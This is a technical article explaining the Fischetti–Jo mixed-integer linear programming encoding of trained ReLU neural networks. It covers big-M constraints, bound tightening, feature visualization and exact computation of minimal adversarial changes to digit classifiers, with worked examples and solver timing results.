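# The Fischetti–Jo mixed-integer encoding of ReLU neural networks

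## What the encoding does and where it came from

The Fischetti–Jo encoding represents a trained neural network as a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be 0 or 1. A general-purpose optimization solver can then search over the network's inputs. If the solver runs to completion, it returns an input that maximizes or minimizes a chosen quantity and proves, up to its numerical tolerances, that no allowed input does better. The quantity might be the output of a single neuron, or the total change to an image that makes the network misclassify it.

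Matteo Fischetti of the University of Padova and Jason Jo of the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms developed the method in 2017, at about the same time as several other groups. In *Deep neural networks and mixed integer linear optimization* (2018), Fischetti and Jo tested it on small networks that classify handwritten digits.

### Networks, programs and proofs

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, sums the results and adds a constant, called the bias, to get its pre-activation. It then applies a fixed function to the pre-activation. In the networks considered here, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, t), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training sets the weights and biases, usually by many small adjustments that reduce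 the error on examples with known answers. The trained network is then merely a function, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) put it in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*.

In a ReLU network, all the inputs that switch on the same set of neurons form a region, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input. A network with N neurons can have up to 2^N regions, one for each combination of neurons switched on or off. Five neurons have 32 such combinations, but a single layer of five neurons with two inputs can produce at most 16 regions, whatever its weights. Fang and Serra (2026), in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs and five neurons that has 12 regions.

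Finding the best input within one region is easy because it is a linear program, which maximizes or minimizes a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The full problem is harder because there are so many regions. A 0-1 mixed-integer linear program (0-1 MILP) covers them all at once by adding variables that must equal 0 or 1. The encoding gives each ReLU one such variable to record whether the neuron is on or off.

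A toy network shows how a solver gets from there to a proof. Take one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons, and the output

y = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5).

The output is 0 for negative x, climbs to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The solver has no such picture to look at. It begins with the LP relaxation, the easier linear program obtained by letting every 0-1 variable take any value in between. With the tightest valid limits on each neuron, the relaxation allows the first neuron to be three-quarters "on" at x = 0.5 and to put out 0.75, where the real neuron puts out 0.5. The relaxed optimum is therefore 1.5. No real input reaches 1.5, but the relaxation permits everything the network permits and more, so 1.5 is a ceiling on what any input can achieve. (In a minimization the relaxation supplies a floor.)

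Branch and bound then lowers the ceiling. The solver fixes the first neuron's variable at "off" and solves the relaxation again, which gives a ceiling of 0. It then fixes the same variable at "on" and gets a ceiling of 1, which the actual input x = 0.5 attains. Nothing in the "off" branch can exceed 1, so the solver discards that branch, which proves that the maximum is 1. It never has to fix the second neuron's variable. Larger problems are rarely this easy, and Fang and Serra warn that the search may have to explore as many as 2^N subproblems.

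Solvers often stop before the proof is finished. The optimality gap, the difference between the ceiling and the best value found, measures their progress. Suppose that before any branching the best input found was x = 0.4, where y = 0.8. The ceiling was 1.5, so the gap was 0.7, or 87.5 percent of the best value found. According to *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026), solvers ordinarily keep branching until the gap drops below a tolerance that the user chooses. An interrupted run is still useful because the gap limits how much better the true optimum could be.

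### Adversarial examples and feature visualization

Fischetti and Jo applied the encoding to two problems that researchers had until then mostly attacked with approximate methods.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term and posed the search as an optimization problem of finding the smallest change to an image that gives it a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They considered the exact problem hard, so they approximated it with a gradient-based method, which produced a misclassified near-copy of every image they tried. For one small digit classifier, distortions averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors,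 so random testing would have missed the weakness. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a simpler and faster way to generate such inputs.

These attacks can show that a network is vulnerable, but when one fails, an adversarial example may still exist within the allowed range. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point to several published defenses that seemed to work until someone designed a new attack. Given enough time, an exact (or complete) verifier either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. If time runs out first, the case stays undecided.

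Feature visualization is a way to study what a neuron detects by searching for an input that makes it respond as strongly as possible. Fischetti and Jo took the idea from 2009 work by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues. Szegedy and colleagues used a version in which they picked the held-out images that excited a given neuron most. When they did the same for random combinations of neurons, the images looked just as coherent. This is a reason to be cautious about reading meaning into single neurons, even when an input is proven to maximize a neuron's response.

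The usual tool for both problems is gradient search, which starts from some input and repeatedly moves in the direction that raises the objective fastest. It is fast but can get stuck. In the toy network above, the gradient is zero at every negative x, so a search that starts there doesn't move and returns a best value of 0. Fischetti and Jo had the same problem with their digit networks. In many cases, their gradient-based program found no meaningful input that raised the neuron's activation above zero. They describe that program as preliminary, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a well-tuned gradient method would have done.

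Gradient methods have improved since. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu et al., 2025) introduces one that restarts from a random perturbation of its best input whenever progress stalls. It matched other local search methods on smaller networks and outperformed them on larger ones, including some methods that solve a small linear program or MILP at each step. All of these methods return a good input, but none gives an upper bound on how much better another input might be.

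Fischetti and Jo also proposed combining the two approaches, but did not test this. Running any allowed input through the network gives a valid solution of the encoded program, so the solver could start from the best input that a gradient search finds.

### Why the weights must be fixed

The encoding applies only to a trained network. Fang and Serra describe optimizing over such a network, where the parameters are given and the inputs vary, as the mirror image of training, where the inputs are given and the parameters vary.

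The encoding is linear only when the weights are fixed. A neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies the output x of a neuron in the first by a weight w. If training has already set w to 0.3, the term is 0.3x, which is linear in the unknown x. During training, w is unknown, and so is x, because it depends on the previous layer's weights. The term wx is then a product of two variables (a bilinear term), which a linear program cannot include. Such terms appear in every layer after the first hidden layer, whose inputs are the known training data.

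Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) also assume fixed weights in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, because they do not consider re-learning. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) concerns guarantees about the training process and treats the weights as variables, which makes its constraints quadratic.

Fischetti and Jo's second argument against using the encoding for training is weaker. They say that training a network to a proven optimum would be unwise even if a solver could do it, because the parameters that best fit the training examples may also fit accidental features of those examples and so do worse on new data. They base this on earlier experience with mixed-integer methods in training, citing a 2016 study by Fischetti of support vector machines, a different type of classifier. The argument is plausible for neural networks, but the cited evidence is indirect. Even without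 this argument, the bilinear terms would rule out the encoding for training.

Fischetti and Jo observe that overfitting becomes desirable once the weights are fixed, because someone looking for an adversarial example wants the input that best exploits the quirks of that particular network. This holds when the network itself is the object of study. Huchette and colleagues distinguish this case from another common one, in which the network stands in for something else, such as a chemical process or a sales forecast. In that second case, the quirks are harmful. Fang and Serra trained networks to predict revenue from advertising decisions, used a solver to find the spending plan with the highest predicted revenue, and compared the prediction with the true value. The solver's proof was sound but applied only to the network's prediction, which was typically too high because maximizing tends to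 select points that the network overestimates.

### Publication and claims to novelty

Fischetti and Jo submitted an early version to CPAIOR 2018, a conference on combining constraint programming, artificial intelligence and operations research, in November 2017. In December they posted a preprint on arXiv, *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs: A Feasibility Study* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017). The journal *Constraints* published the final article online on April 26, 2018 (volume 23, pages 296–309). The article adds two tables of results. One shows the effect of having the solver spend less time computing limits for each neuron, and the other shows the effect of letting it stop within 1 percent of the optimum.

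Fischetti and Jo write in both versions that they "cannot claim the model is new". The preprint credits Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) with a similar model, which they used in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* to count the regions described above. The journal article adds two more groups: Cheng and colleagues, who computed how much disturbance a classifier can tolerate, and Vincent Tjeng and Russ Tedrake, whose work on verifying networks later became the paper with Kai Xiao. Fischetti and Jo describe all three as independent and almost simultaneous. That is accurate for the papers by Serra and colleagues and by Tjeng and Tedrake, both from November 2017, but Cheng and colleagues had posted theirs in May, half a year before the CPAIOR submission.

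Fischetti and Jo do claim that, to the best of their knowledge, their applications and their discussion of the model are original. In the preprint, they write of "two new applications"; in the article, they drop the word "new" but keep the general claim. The claim is stronger for feature visualization, since the three other groups had different aims. The work on adversarial examples clearly overlaps with that of Cheng and colleagues, who had already pointed out that their method also computes minimally perturbed inputs that the network classifies differently. Fischetti and Jo emphasize that a user can control the result by adding further linear conditions to the program, for instance to specify the wrong label that the network must give or to cap the change to any one pixel.

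Finding a valid solution to the Fischetti–Jo model is trivial because every allowed input yields one, whereas in many 0-1 MILPs with similar on/off constraints, finding any valid solution is hard. All the difficulty lies in proving that a solution is the best.

Their remaining contribution is a set of tests of bound tightening, which means computing smaller valid limits on each neuron before solving the main problem. This idea was not new either. Cheng and colleagues had derived such limits by simple interval arithmetic, and Fischetti and Jo say their procedure is in the spirit of a 2016 paper, co-written by Fischetti, about on/off constraints in general. Their procedure takes more computation for each limit because it solves smaller optimization problems layer by layer, and they measured how much solving time this saved.

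Later authors have mostly not credited the model to Fischetti and Jo alone. Huchette and colleagues list them among those who recognized early that mixed-integer programming can verify a network without false assurances and, given enough time, always reach an answer. Fang and Serra credit them specifically with stating the on/off rule as a logical condition that the solver converts into inequalities. The inequality version, known as the big-M formulation, was still the most widely used for ReLU networks in the literature as of March 2026, according to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026).

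## Writing a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program

### One neuron

Most of the derivation concerns one equation, x = max(0, wᵀy + b), where y is the list of outputs from the previous layer, w and b are the trained weights and bias, and x is the neuron's output. With the weights fixed, the pre-activation wᵀy + b is linear in y, so only the maximum needs to be reformulated.

Fischetti and Jo begin by writing the pre-activation as the difference of two nonnegative variables:

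wᵀy + b = x − s, with x ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0.

The variable x should hold the positive part of the pre-activation and s the negative part. A pre-activation of 3 should give x = 3 and s = 0, and one of −2 should give x = 0 and s = 2. But these constraints alone also allow x = 5 and s = 7 for a pre-activation of −2, because adding the same amount to both variables leaves their difference unchanged. A solver maximizing x would therefore return an output that the network never produces.

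What is missing is a rule that at least one of the two variables equals zero. Adding the sum x + s to a minimization objective might seem to achieve this without any 0-1 variable. But when one of the two is zero, x + s is the absolute value of the pre-activation, so the solver would favor inputs that bring the pre-activation close to zero, whatever the user wanted to find. Requiring the product x·s to equal zero would be correct, but it would bring in a product of two variables. Fischetti and Jo instead add a variable z that must be 0 or 1, and two indicator constraints, each of which applies only when z has a particular value:

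z = 1 → x ≤ 0
z = 0 → s ≤ 0

So z = 1 means that the neuron is off, and z = 0 means that it is on. Modern solvers accept indicator constraints directly. They either handle them during the search or convert them into ordinary inequalities:

x ≤ M⁺(1 − z)
s ≤ M⁻z

The big-M constants M⁺ and M⁻ are valid upper bounds on x and s, so the pre-activation always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. When z = 1, the first inequality forces x to zero, and the second reduces to s ≤ M⁻, which excludes nothing. When z = 0, the second inequality forces s to zero, and the first excludes nothing.

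Many later authors use the opposite convention, in which the 0-1 variable equals 1 when the neuron is on, as in MIPVerify, the verification program by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake. They usually write the limits on the pre-activation as L and U. Replacing z with 1 − z, M⁺ with U and M⁻ with −L converts the Fischetti–Jo encoding to this convention.

### The whole network

To encode a network, one writes these constraints for every neuron and uses the x variables of each layer as the inputs of the next. If the last layer has no ReLU, it needs only the linear equation. Each network input also needs a lower and an upper limit, such as 0 and 1 for the brightness of a pixel. The objective can be any linear expression in the variables.

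Networks that process images often contain pooling units, which combine several values y₁, …, yₜ into one output x. Average pooling is already linear. For max pooling, Fischetti and Jo use a 0-1 variable zᵢ for each yᵢ and require exactly one zᵢ to equal 1. They also require x ≥ yᵢ for every i, and x ≤ yᵢ whenever zᵢ = 1. The zᵢ that equals 1 therefore marks a value that attains the maximum.

Fixing the network's input fixes every x and s in the program. The input determines the first layer's pre-activations, each pre-activation determines one x and one s, and the x values determine the next layer's pre-activations, just as in the network's own calculation. Only the z of a neuron whose pre-activation is exactly zero can still vary, because x and s are then both zero whether z is 0 or 1.

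The user can therefore start the solver from a gradient-search result by recording just x, s and z for each neuron. Fischetti and Jo suggest improving such a solution with general-purpose search methods for mixed-integer programs, such as local branching and proximity search. Choosing the z values first doesn't work as well, because there may be no input that produces the chosen pattern. Extra conditions on the output also remove the guarantee that every input gives a solution. For example, if the user requires a particular wrong label, only inputs to which the network assigns that label count as solutions, and there may be none.

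### Computing the big-M constants

Any valid constants give the right answer in the end, but large ones slow the solver down because they weaken the LP relaxation. Once z may take any value between 0 and 1, x and s can both be positive. Eliminating z from the two inequalities shows how far x can rise when the pre-activation is p:

x ≤ M⁺(p + M⁻) / (M⁺ + M⁻)

At p = 0 the true output is 0. The relaxation allows 0.5 if both constants are 1, and 50 if both are 100.

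Interval arithmetic finds valid constants with the least computation. To get the upper limit of a pre-activation, one multiplies each positive weight by the largest value its input can take and each negative weight by the smallest, then adds the products and the bias. To get the lower limit, one swaps largest and smallest. The method ignores dependencies between a neuron's inputs, so it may combine values that never occur together. The errors accumulate from layer to layer. Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) report in *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* that the constants typically grow exponentially with depth.

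Solvers propagate limits in this way on their own, but Fischetti and Jo found the results rather inaccurate. Their bound-tightening procedure works as follows:

1. Start with the first hidden layer and move forward one layer at a time.
2. For the current neuron, remove all other neurons in its layer and all later layers from the program. None of them affects its pre-activation. Keep the neuron's own on/off rule, because without it x and s could rise together forever.
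3. Maximize x over all allowed inputs to get M⁺. Then maximize s to get M⁻.
4. If the solver runs out of time, use the ceiling it has proved so far. This may be higher than the true maximum, but it is still valid. The best value found so far would not be safe, because it may be too low and would then exclude real inputs.
5. Use the new constants in every later calculation.

Each of these smaller problems is a 0-1 MILP, but it already has tight constants for all the earlier layers. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on one another, so several computers can share the work. In their preprint, Fischetti and Jo allowed five minutes for each constant, and only a few calculations for the largest networks reached that limit.

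The constants depend on the weights and the range of allowed inputs, but not on any particular image. The user can therefore compute them once per network, save them and reuse them for every query over the same input range.

### A worked example

Take a network with two inputs a and b, each between 0 and 1, and three neurons:

h1 = max(0, a − b)
h2 = max(0, a − b − 0.5)
g = max(0, h1 − 2·h2)

In the first layer, a − b lies between −1 and 1, so h1 has M⁺ = 1 and M⁻ = 1, and h2 has M⁺ = 0.5 and M⁻ = 1.5. Interval arithmetic finds these values exactly. The bounds for g depend on the method used to compute them.

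Interval arithmetic uses only the separate ranges of h1 (0 to 1) and h2 (0 to 0.5). It combines h1 = 0 with h2 = 0.5 to get a lower limit of −1, and h1 = 1 with h2 = 0 to get an upper limit of 1. Neither combination can occur. For example, when h2 is 0.5, a − b must be 1, so h1 is also 1.

The LP relaxation keeps the link between h1 and h2 but loosens the constraints on each neuron. The largest pre-activation it allows is 0.75, at a − b = 0.5 with h1 = 0.75 and h2 = 0. The smallest is −0.5, at a = b with h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.25.

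In the actual network, the pre-activation of g is 0 when a − b is negative, rises to 0.5 at a − b = 0.5, and returns to 0 at a − b = 1. (It is half the output of the one-input toy network discussed earlier, with a − b in place of x.)

| Method | Pre-activation of g | M⁺ | M⁻ | Does g need a 0-1 variable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| LP relaxation | −0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Yes |
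| Exact | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No |

With the exact limits, M⁻ is 0, so s must be 0 and g equals h1 − 2·h2. A neuron needs a 0-1 variable only if it is unstable, meaning its known limits allow both negative and positive pre-activations. The two methods that need less computation leave g unstable even though its pre-activation is never negative.

An implementation should pass the limits after the ReLU from one layer to the next, with negative values replaced by 0, as in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*. Otherwise, interval arithmetic would give g a range of −2 to 4. When the solver uses only the LP relaxation, it should maximize and minimize the pre-activation itself. Maximizing x under a relaxed on/off rule with M⁺ = M⁻ = 1 would give 0.875 instead of 0.75.

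Reusing constants across queries can leave unnecessary 0-1 variables in the program. In the example, suppose a query concerns only inputs with a at least 0.8 and b at most 0.2. Then a − b is at least 0.6, so h1 and h2 are always on and neither needs a 0-1 variable. Constants computed for the full range of inputs are still valid, but using them keeps both variables in the program. MIPVerify computes new limits for the region in each query.

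### Why the relaxation stays weak

The relaxation can be loose even with the smallest valid constants. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, give the example of a single neuron, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Its pre-activation ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the smallest valid constants are M⁺ = 0.5 and M⁻ = 1.5. At the corner (1, 0), the pre-activation is −0.5 and the true output is 0. But with z = 0.5, the relaxation allows an output of 0.25 and s = 0.75.

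This happens because the big-M inequalities involve the inputs only through the pre-activation, which is −0.5 both at (1, 0) and at the center of the square, (0.5, 0.5). The inequalities therefore allow the same outputs at both points. Every linear relaxation must allow 0.25 at the center, because that point lies halfway between (0, 0), where the output is 0, and (1, 1), where it is 0.5. A relaxation can exclude 0.25 at (1, 0) by adding the inequality "output ≤ 0.5·x₂", which holds for every input in the square.

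The relaxation's error can be arbitrarily large. Anderson and colleagues consider a neuron that adds up n inputs, each between −1 and 1, where n is even. When the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows an output of n/2.

They describe two formulations that give the tightest possible relaxation of a single neuron. One gives each neuron its own copy of all its inputs, which adds many variables. For a network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of eight neurons each, their formulas give 7,208 continuous variables, compared with 808 for big-M. This formulation performed poorly in their experiments.

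The other adds no variables but has one upper limit on the output for every subset of the neuron's inputs. The two-input neuron above has four such limits: the two big-M inequalities and two new ones,

output ≤ x₁ − 0.5(1 − z)
output ≤ x₂ − 0.5(1 − z)

A neuron with 784 inputs would have 2^784 of these inequalities, far too many to write down. Anderson and colleagues therefore start from the big-M program, solve its relaxation, and add only inequalities that the relaxed solution violates. Finding the most violated one takes time proportional to the number of inputs. On networks that classify handwritten digits, a few rounds of this reduced the time the commercial solver Gurobi needed for verification problems by orders of magnitude. Tightness is guaranteed only for each neuron separately, so the relaxation of the whole network can still be loose.

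Plate and colleagues describe a family of partition-based formulations that fall between the big-M program and the version with copied inputs. These formulations let the user trade size against tightness, and in some applications they did better than either of the other two.

### Whether tightening pays

Fischetti and Jo found that tightening greatly shortened the solving time for their larger networks. But the procedure requires solving two optimization problems for every neuron, and computing the exact limits is NP-hard, so later users have often solved only the LP relaxation of each problem.

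Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, compared LP and MILP limits on 96 digit classifiers, allowing up to an hour to compute each limit. The LP limits were very close to the MILP limits and took much less time to compute. The difference grew with network depth, and in the worst case, in a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, an LP limit was twice as large as the corresponding MILP limit.

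They then used the limits in verification problems, with ten images for each of four network shapes. They solved the most problems to optimality with the MILP limits. When they counted problems solved to within 1 percent, the LP limits did better overall, though the MILP limits were still best for the deepest networks. For shallow networks, a crude formula worked about as well as either. That formula gives even looser limits than interval arithmetic. In the worked example, it would place the pre-activation of g between −7.5 and 7.5. The comparison somewhat favors the limits that take longer to compute, because Badilla and colleagues did not deduct tightening time from the time allowed for verification. They suggest using the crude formula for the first layers, LP limits for the middle layers and MILP limits for the deepest layers, but they did not test this combination.

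Plate and colleagues ran a larger test on 1,080 networks with one to ten hidden layers, each trained to approximate one of three mathematical functions of two variables. They used Gurobi to minimize each network's output with a time limit of 300 seconds, once with constants from interval arithmetic and once with constants from LP-based tightening. Tightening reduced the distance between the lower and upper limits to 0.54 of its original value, as a geometric mean. For the problems that Gurobi solved both ways, solving time fell to 0.57 of the original, also as a geometric mean. The number of problems solved within the time limit hardly rose.

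LP-based tightening therefore made solvable problems faster to solve but made few others solvable. In one ten-layer network, it reduced the constants in the last layer by a factor of about 100, but they still grew exponentially with depth. These results may not apply directly to image classifiers, which have hundreds of inputs. Two-thirds of the networks also used a ReLU variant with capped output.

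Plate and colleagues did not test exact tightening because they thought the computation time it requires would quickly outweigh the time it saves later. That is reasonable for a network that is optimized only once, but Fischetti and Jo intended to reuse one set of constants for many images.

Changing the network itself can help much more. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* describes training penalties that favor small constants and few unstable neurons, which reduced solving times by up to four orders of magnitude. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* proves that setting weights to zero never widens the limits from interval arithmetic, as long as the other weights stay the same. Both approaches suit networks that stand in for another function, but they don't help verify a network already in use, because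 any proof would apply only to the altered network.

### Current use

In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) describe big-M as still the leading formulation as of September 2026 and cite Fischetti and Jo among its sources. They also write that even the best solvers can handle only relatively small networks with a few hidden layers.

*DCEmbed* (Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues, 2026) calls big-M a standard exact encoding but proposes a local search method that uses no 0-1 variables for the neurons and does not prove that its solution is optimal. In one planning problem, this method reached the optimum about five times faster than Gurobi's machine-learning package.

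The *Bibliography* for the Gurobi Machine Learning package lists both Fischetti and Jo's article and the one by Anderson and colleagues. According to Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Formulations*, the package creates one variable for each pre-activation and sets the neuron's output to the maximum of that variable and 0, with a constraint type built into the solver. The encoding is exact, but the package does not write out either article's formulation itself, and the user does not specify z, M⁺ or M⁻.

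Gogeta, a Julia package, follows Fischetti and Jo more closely. Gogeta's *Formulation of NNs with the big-M approach* names their article as the basis of its formulation. Users can choose among several tightening methods, spread the work over parallel processes, and supply constants saved from an earlier run. The package can also delete neurons that are always off to make the program smaller. Gogeta's *Neural Networks* lists a second option, called Psplits, for a tighter relaxation.

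## Finding inputs with the program, and how large a network it can handle

### Maximizing one neuron

To see what a neuron responds to, the user makes its output x the objective and has the solver maximize it over all allowed inputs. Fischetti and Jo did this for a small classifier trained on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network had three hidden layers of eight neurons each and an output layer with one score per digit, and it classified 93.04 percent of the test images correctly. With tightened limits on each neuron, the solver found each neuron's best input and proved it optimal within a second, often much faster. Without tightening, it took more than ten times as long.

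The tightening procedure does the same calculation when it computes M⁺, so someone who computes exact limits for a whole network can save the input that attains each M⁺ and get the feature visualizations without further computation.

In the small network from the previous section, with g = max(0, h1 − 2·h2), the solver would return 0.5, at some point where a − b = 0.5. Gradient ascent finds this value if it starts where a is larger than b. Half of all random starting points have a smaller than b, and there the gradient is zero, as at negative x in the one-input toy network. A common remedy is to maximize a neuron's pre-activation instead of its output, but the pre-activation is also flat in this region.

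Gradient ascent nevertheless remains common. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes it as a simple approach, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) relies on it.

Fischetti and Jo could see no pattern in their optimal images. The solver had proved the images optimal, so a poor search can't be the reason. But the images reveal little about how the neurons respond to real digits, because the solver may pick any combination of 784 gray levels, and hardly any of these look like a digit. For a neuron in the first layer, one can find the optimal image by hand, by making each pixel white if its weight is positive and black if its weight is negative, however small the weight. If a pixel near the edge is black in every training image, training leaves its weight near its random starting value. The optimal image then has random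 specks there, which probably account for some of the noise.

There may also be more than one best input. In the small example, (0.5, 0), (0.7, 0.2) and (1, 0.5) all give g = 0.5, and the solver returns only one of them.

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), maximizing a neuron's activation typically gives no interpretable pattern for many neurons. Changing the set of images to search can help. In one such search, the best input for the class "baseball" looked much like a baseball. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) raises a more basic objection. It judges a visualization by how well it helps someone predict the neuron's response to new images, and the location of a function's peak reveals little about its values elsewhere without strong assumptions about the function. This objection applies even when an exact solver finds the true peak.

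Kronqvist, Misener and Tsay (2022), in *P-split formulations*, later computed related exact visualizations. They maximized the score of a chosen digit instead of the activation of a hidden neuron, and limited the total brightness of the image to that of five or ten white pixels, mainly to keep the problems solvable. With the big-M formulation, Gurobi took 21 to 25 seconds on average for networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and 113 to 176 seconds for two layers of 75. These averages somewhat understate the solution times because they cover only the problems that Gurobi solved within half an hour under every formulation tested. A partition-based formulation with four groups of inputs reduced the average times for the larger networks to between 84 and 124 seconds.

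### Finding the smallest change that fools the network

For an adversarial example, the objective is the total change to a correctly classified image. To measure it, Fischetti and Jo add a variable dⱼ for each pixel. If pⱼ is the pixel's original value and xⱼ its new one, then

−dⱼ ≤ xⱼ − pⱼ ≤ dⱼ

and the solver minimizes the sum of all the dⱼ. The constraints would allow dⱼ to be larger than the actual change, but minimizing the sum pushes it down to the exact size of the change.

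Fischetti and Jo set the target label by adding 5 to the true digit, modulo 10, so the network had to misclassify a 0 as a 5 and a 6 as a 1. The target label's score had to be at least 1.2 times every other score, which takes nine linear inequalities.

Changing two or three pixels was often enough, partly because the objective counts only the total change. The best strategy is then to concentrate the change on the pixels with the greatest effect and push each one as far toward black or white as necessary. The total change is small, but a person might easily notice the altered pixels. In a variant, Fischetti and Jo limited the change to each pixel by adding the constraint dⱼ ≤ 0.2, and the solver then had to change more pixels. They also mention limiting the number of changed pixels, which would require an extra 0-1 variable for each pixel.

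A proven optimum is also a certificate. If the smallest total change is 2.5, no image with a smaller total change gets the target label by the required margin. The certificate covers only that target and margin. To rule out every misclassification within some distance, the user would have to run the query for all nine wrong digits, with the smallest margin that counts as an error, and take the lowest result. If a run is interrupted, its proven lower bound is a weaker certificate.

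Suppose the original input in the small example is a = b = 0.2, where g is 0, and a rival score is fixed at 0.25. The 1.2 rule then requires g to be at least 0.3, which happens when a − b is between 0.3 and 0.7. Since a − b starts at 0 and can shift by at most the total change in a and b, the least total change is 0.3, which can be achieved by raising a to 0.5. If the change to each input is capped at 0.2, the least total is still 0.3, but both inputs have to change, for instance by raising a to 0.4 and lowering b to 0.1. With a cap of 0.1, a − b cannot exceed 0.2. The solver would report that the program has no solution, which proves that no adversarial example exists within that cap.

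The 1.2 rule has a loophole. Fischetti and Jo apply a ReLU to the output layer as well, so no score can be negative, but all ten can be 0. The rule then holds, because 0 ≥ 1.2 × 0, even though the network has not picked the target digit. In the small example, if the rival score were 0, the original input would already satisfy the rule, and the solver would report a least change of 0. A user can close the loophole by adding a positive margin, as in

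target score ≥ 1.2 × other score + 0.1.

Certificates computed under the original rule still hold under the stricter one, because an extra restriction cannot lower the minimum. But the image the solver returns under the original rule may not be a real misclassification.

Many classifiers have no ReLU on the last layer, so their scores can be negative. The ratio then fails in another way, because it can accept a target score that is lower than a rival score. For example, a target score of −1.1 passes against a rival score of −1 because −1.1 is greater than 1.2 × (−1) = −1.2. Requiring the target score to exceed every other score by a fixed amount works with or without that ReLU.

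### How long the queries took

Fischetti and Jo timed the adversarial query, without a cap on pixel changes, on five digit classifiers with accuracies between 93 and 96 percent. They used 100 training images per network and gave the commercial solver CPLEX 12.7 up to 300 seconds for each image on a four-core laptop. They ran every query twice, once with the limits CPLEX derives on its own and once with exact limits from the tightening procedure.

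| Network | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Solved without tightening | Solved with exact limits | Average time without tightening | Average time with exact limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8+8+8 | 24 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 2 | 8+8+8+8+8+8 | 48 | 97% | 100% | 48.2 s | 7.5 s |
| 3 | 20+10+8+8 | 46 | 64% | 100% | 158.5 s | 12.1 s |
| 4 | 20+10+8+8+8 | 54 | 24% | 98% | 263.0 s | 43.9 s |
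| 5 | 20+20+10+10+10 | 70 | 7% | 67% | 290.9 s | 171.1 s |

Each unfinished run counts as 300 seconds in the averages, which exclude the time spent on tightening. On the fifth network, tightening also reduced the average optimality gap from 71.8 to 11.4 percent.

The number of neurons doesn't fully determine how hard the queries are to solve. The second network has two more neurons than the third, but CPLEX solved its queries faster, with or without tightening. The third network's wider first layer may be the reason. But Fischetti and Jo tested only one network of each shape, so chance differences in training could also have contributed.

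In another test, they allowed each run up to an hour instead of 300 seconds, and stopped it once the solution was provably within 1 percent of the optimum. For the tightened version, they used limits that were quicker to compute but less exact. Tightening reduced the number of time-outs from 8 to 0 on the third network, from 36 to 0 on the fourth and from 81 to 11 on the fifth. It also reduced the average time on the fifth network from 3,224 to 851 seconds. Accepting a 1 percent gap saved almost no time on the two smallest networks, so the longer time limit probably mattered more than the tolerance on the larger ones.

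Larger networks, such as one with 104 hidden neurons in eight layers and one with 186 in six, took an hour or more. For such cases, Fischetti and Jo recommend heuristics that search a restricted version of the program. Local branching, for instance, allows only a limited number of z variables to differ from their values in the best solution found so far. It can find good adversarial examples, but it cannot prove that no better one exists outside the restricted search.

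### When tightening pays for itself

Computing exact limits took negligible time for the three smallest networks, 1,112 seconds for the fourth and 4,913 seconds for the fifth. The slowest single step took 726 seconds. When Fischetti and Jo capped each calculation at 1 second, the total for the fifth network fell to 72.6 seconds, and the share of its queries solved fell from 67 to 57 percent, compared with 7 percent without tightening. With the cap, the share for the fourth network stayed at 98 percent.

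They got almost identical results by stopping the solver before it began to branch, so most of the benefit came from the relaxation. This fits the later finding by Badilla and colleagues that LP bounds are close to exact ones.

Tightening saves time overall once the number of queries exceeds the extra preparation time divided by the time saved per query. With the quick limits, the average query on the fifth network took 185.0 seconds.

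| Choice on the fifth network | Extra preparation | Saved per query | Pays off after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick limits instead of none | 72.6 s | 105.9 s | 1 query |
| Exact limits instead of none | 4,913.1 s | 119.8 s | about 41 queries |
| Exact limits instead of quick ones | 4,840.5 s | 13.9 s | about 350 queries |

The time limit makes these figures rough. Without tightening, 93 of the 100 runs stopped at 300 seconds, so the true saving is larger and exact limits would make up for the time spent computing them before the 41st query. The figure of 350 is the least certain, because it depends on a small difference between two averages that both include many unfinished runs. On the fourth network, where only two runs in each group reached the limit, the difference was 1.6 seconds and the break-even point would be about 650 queries.

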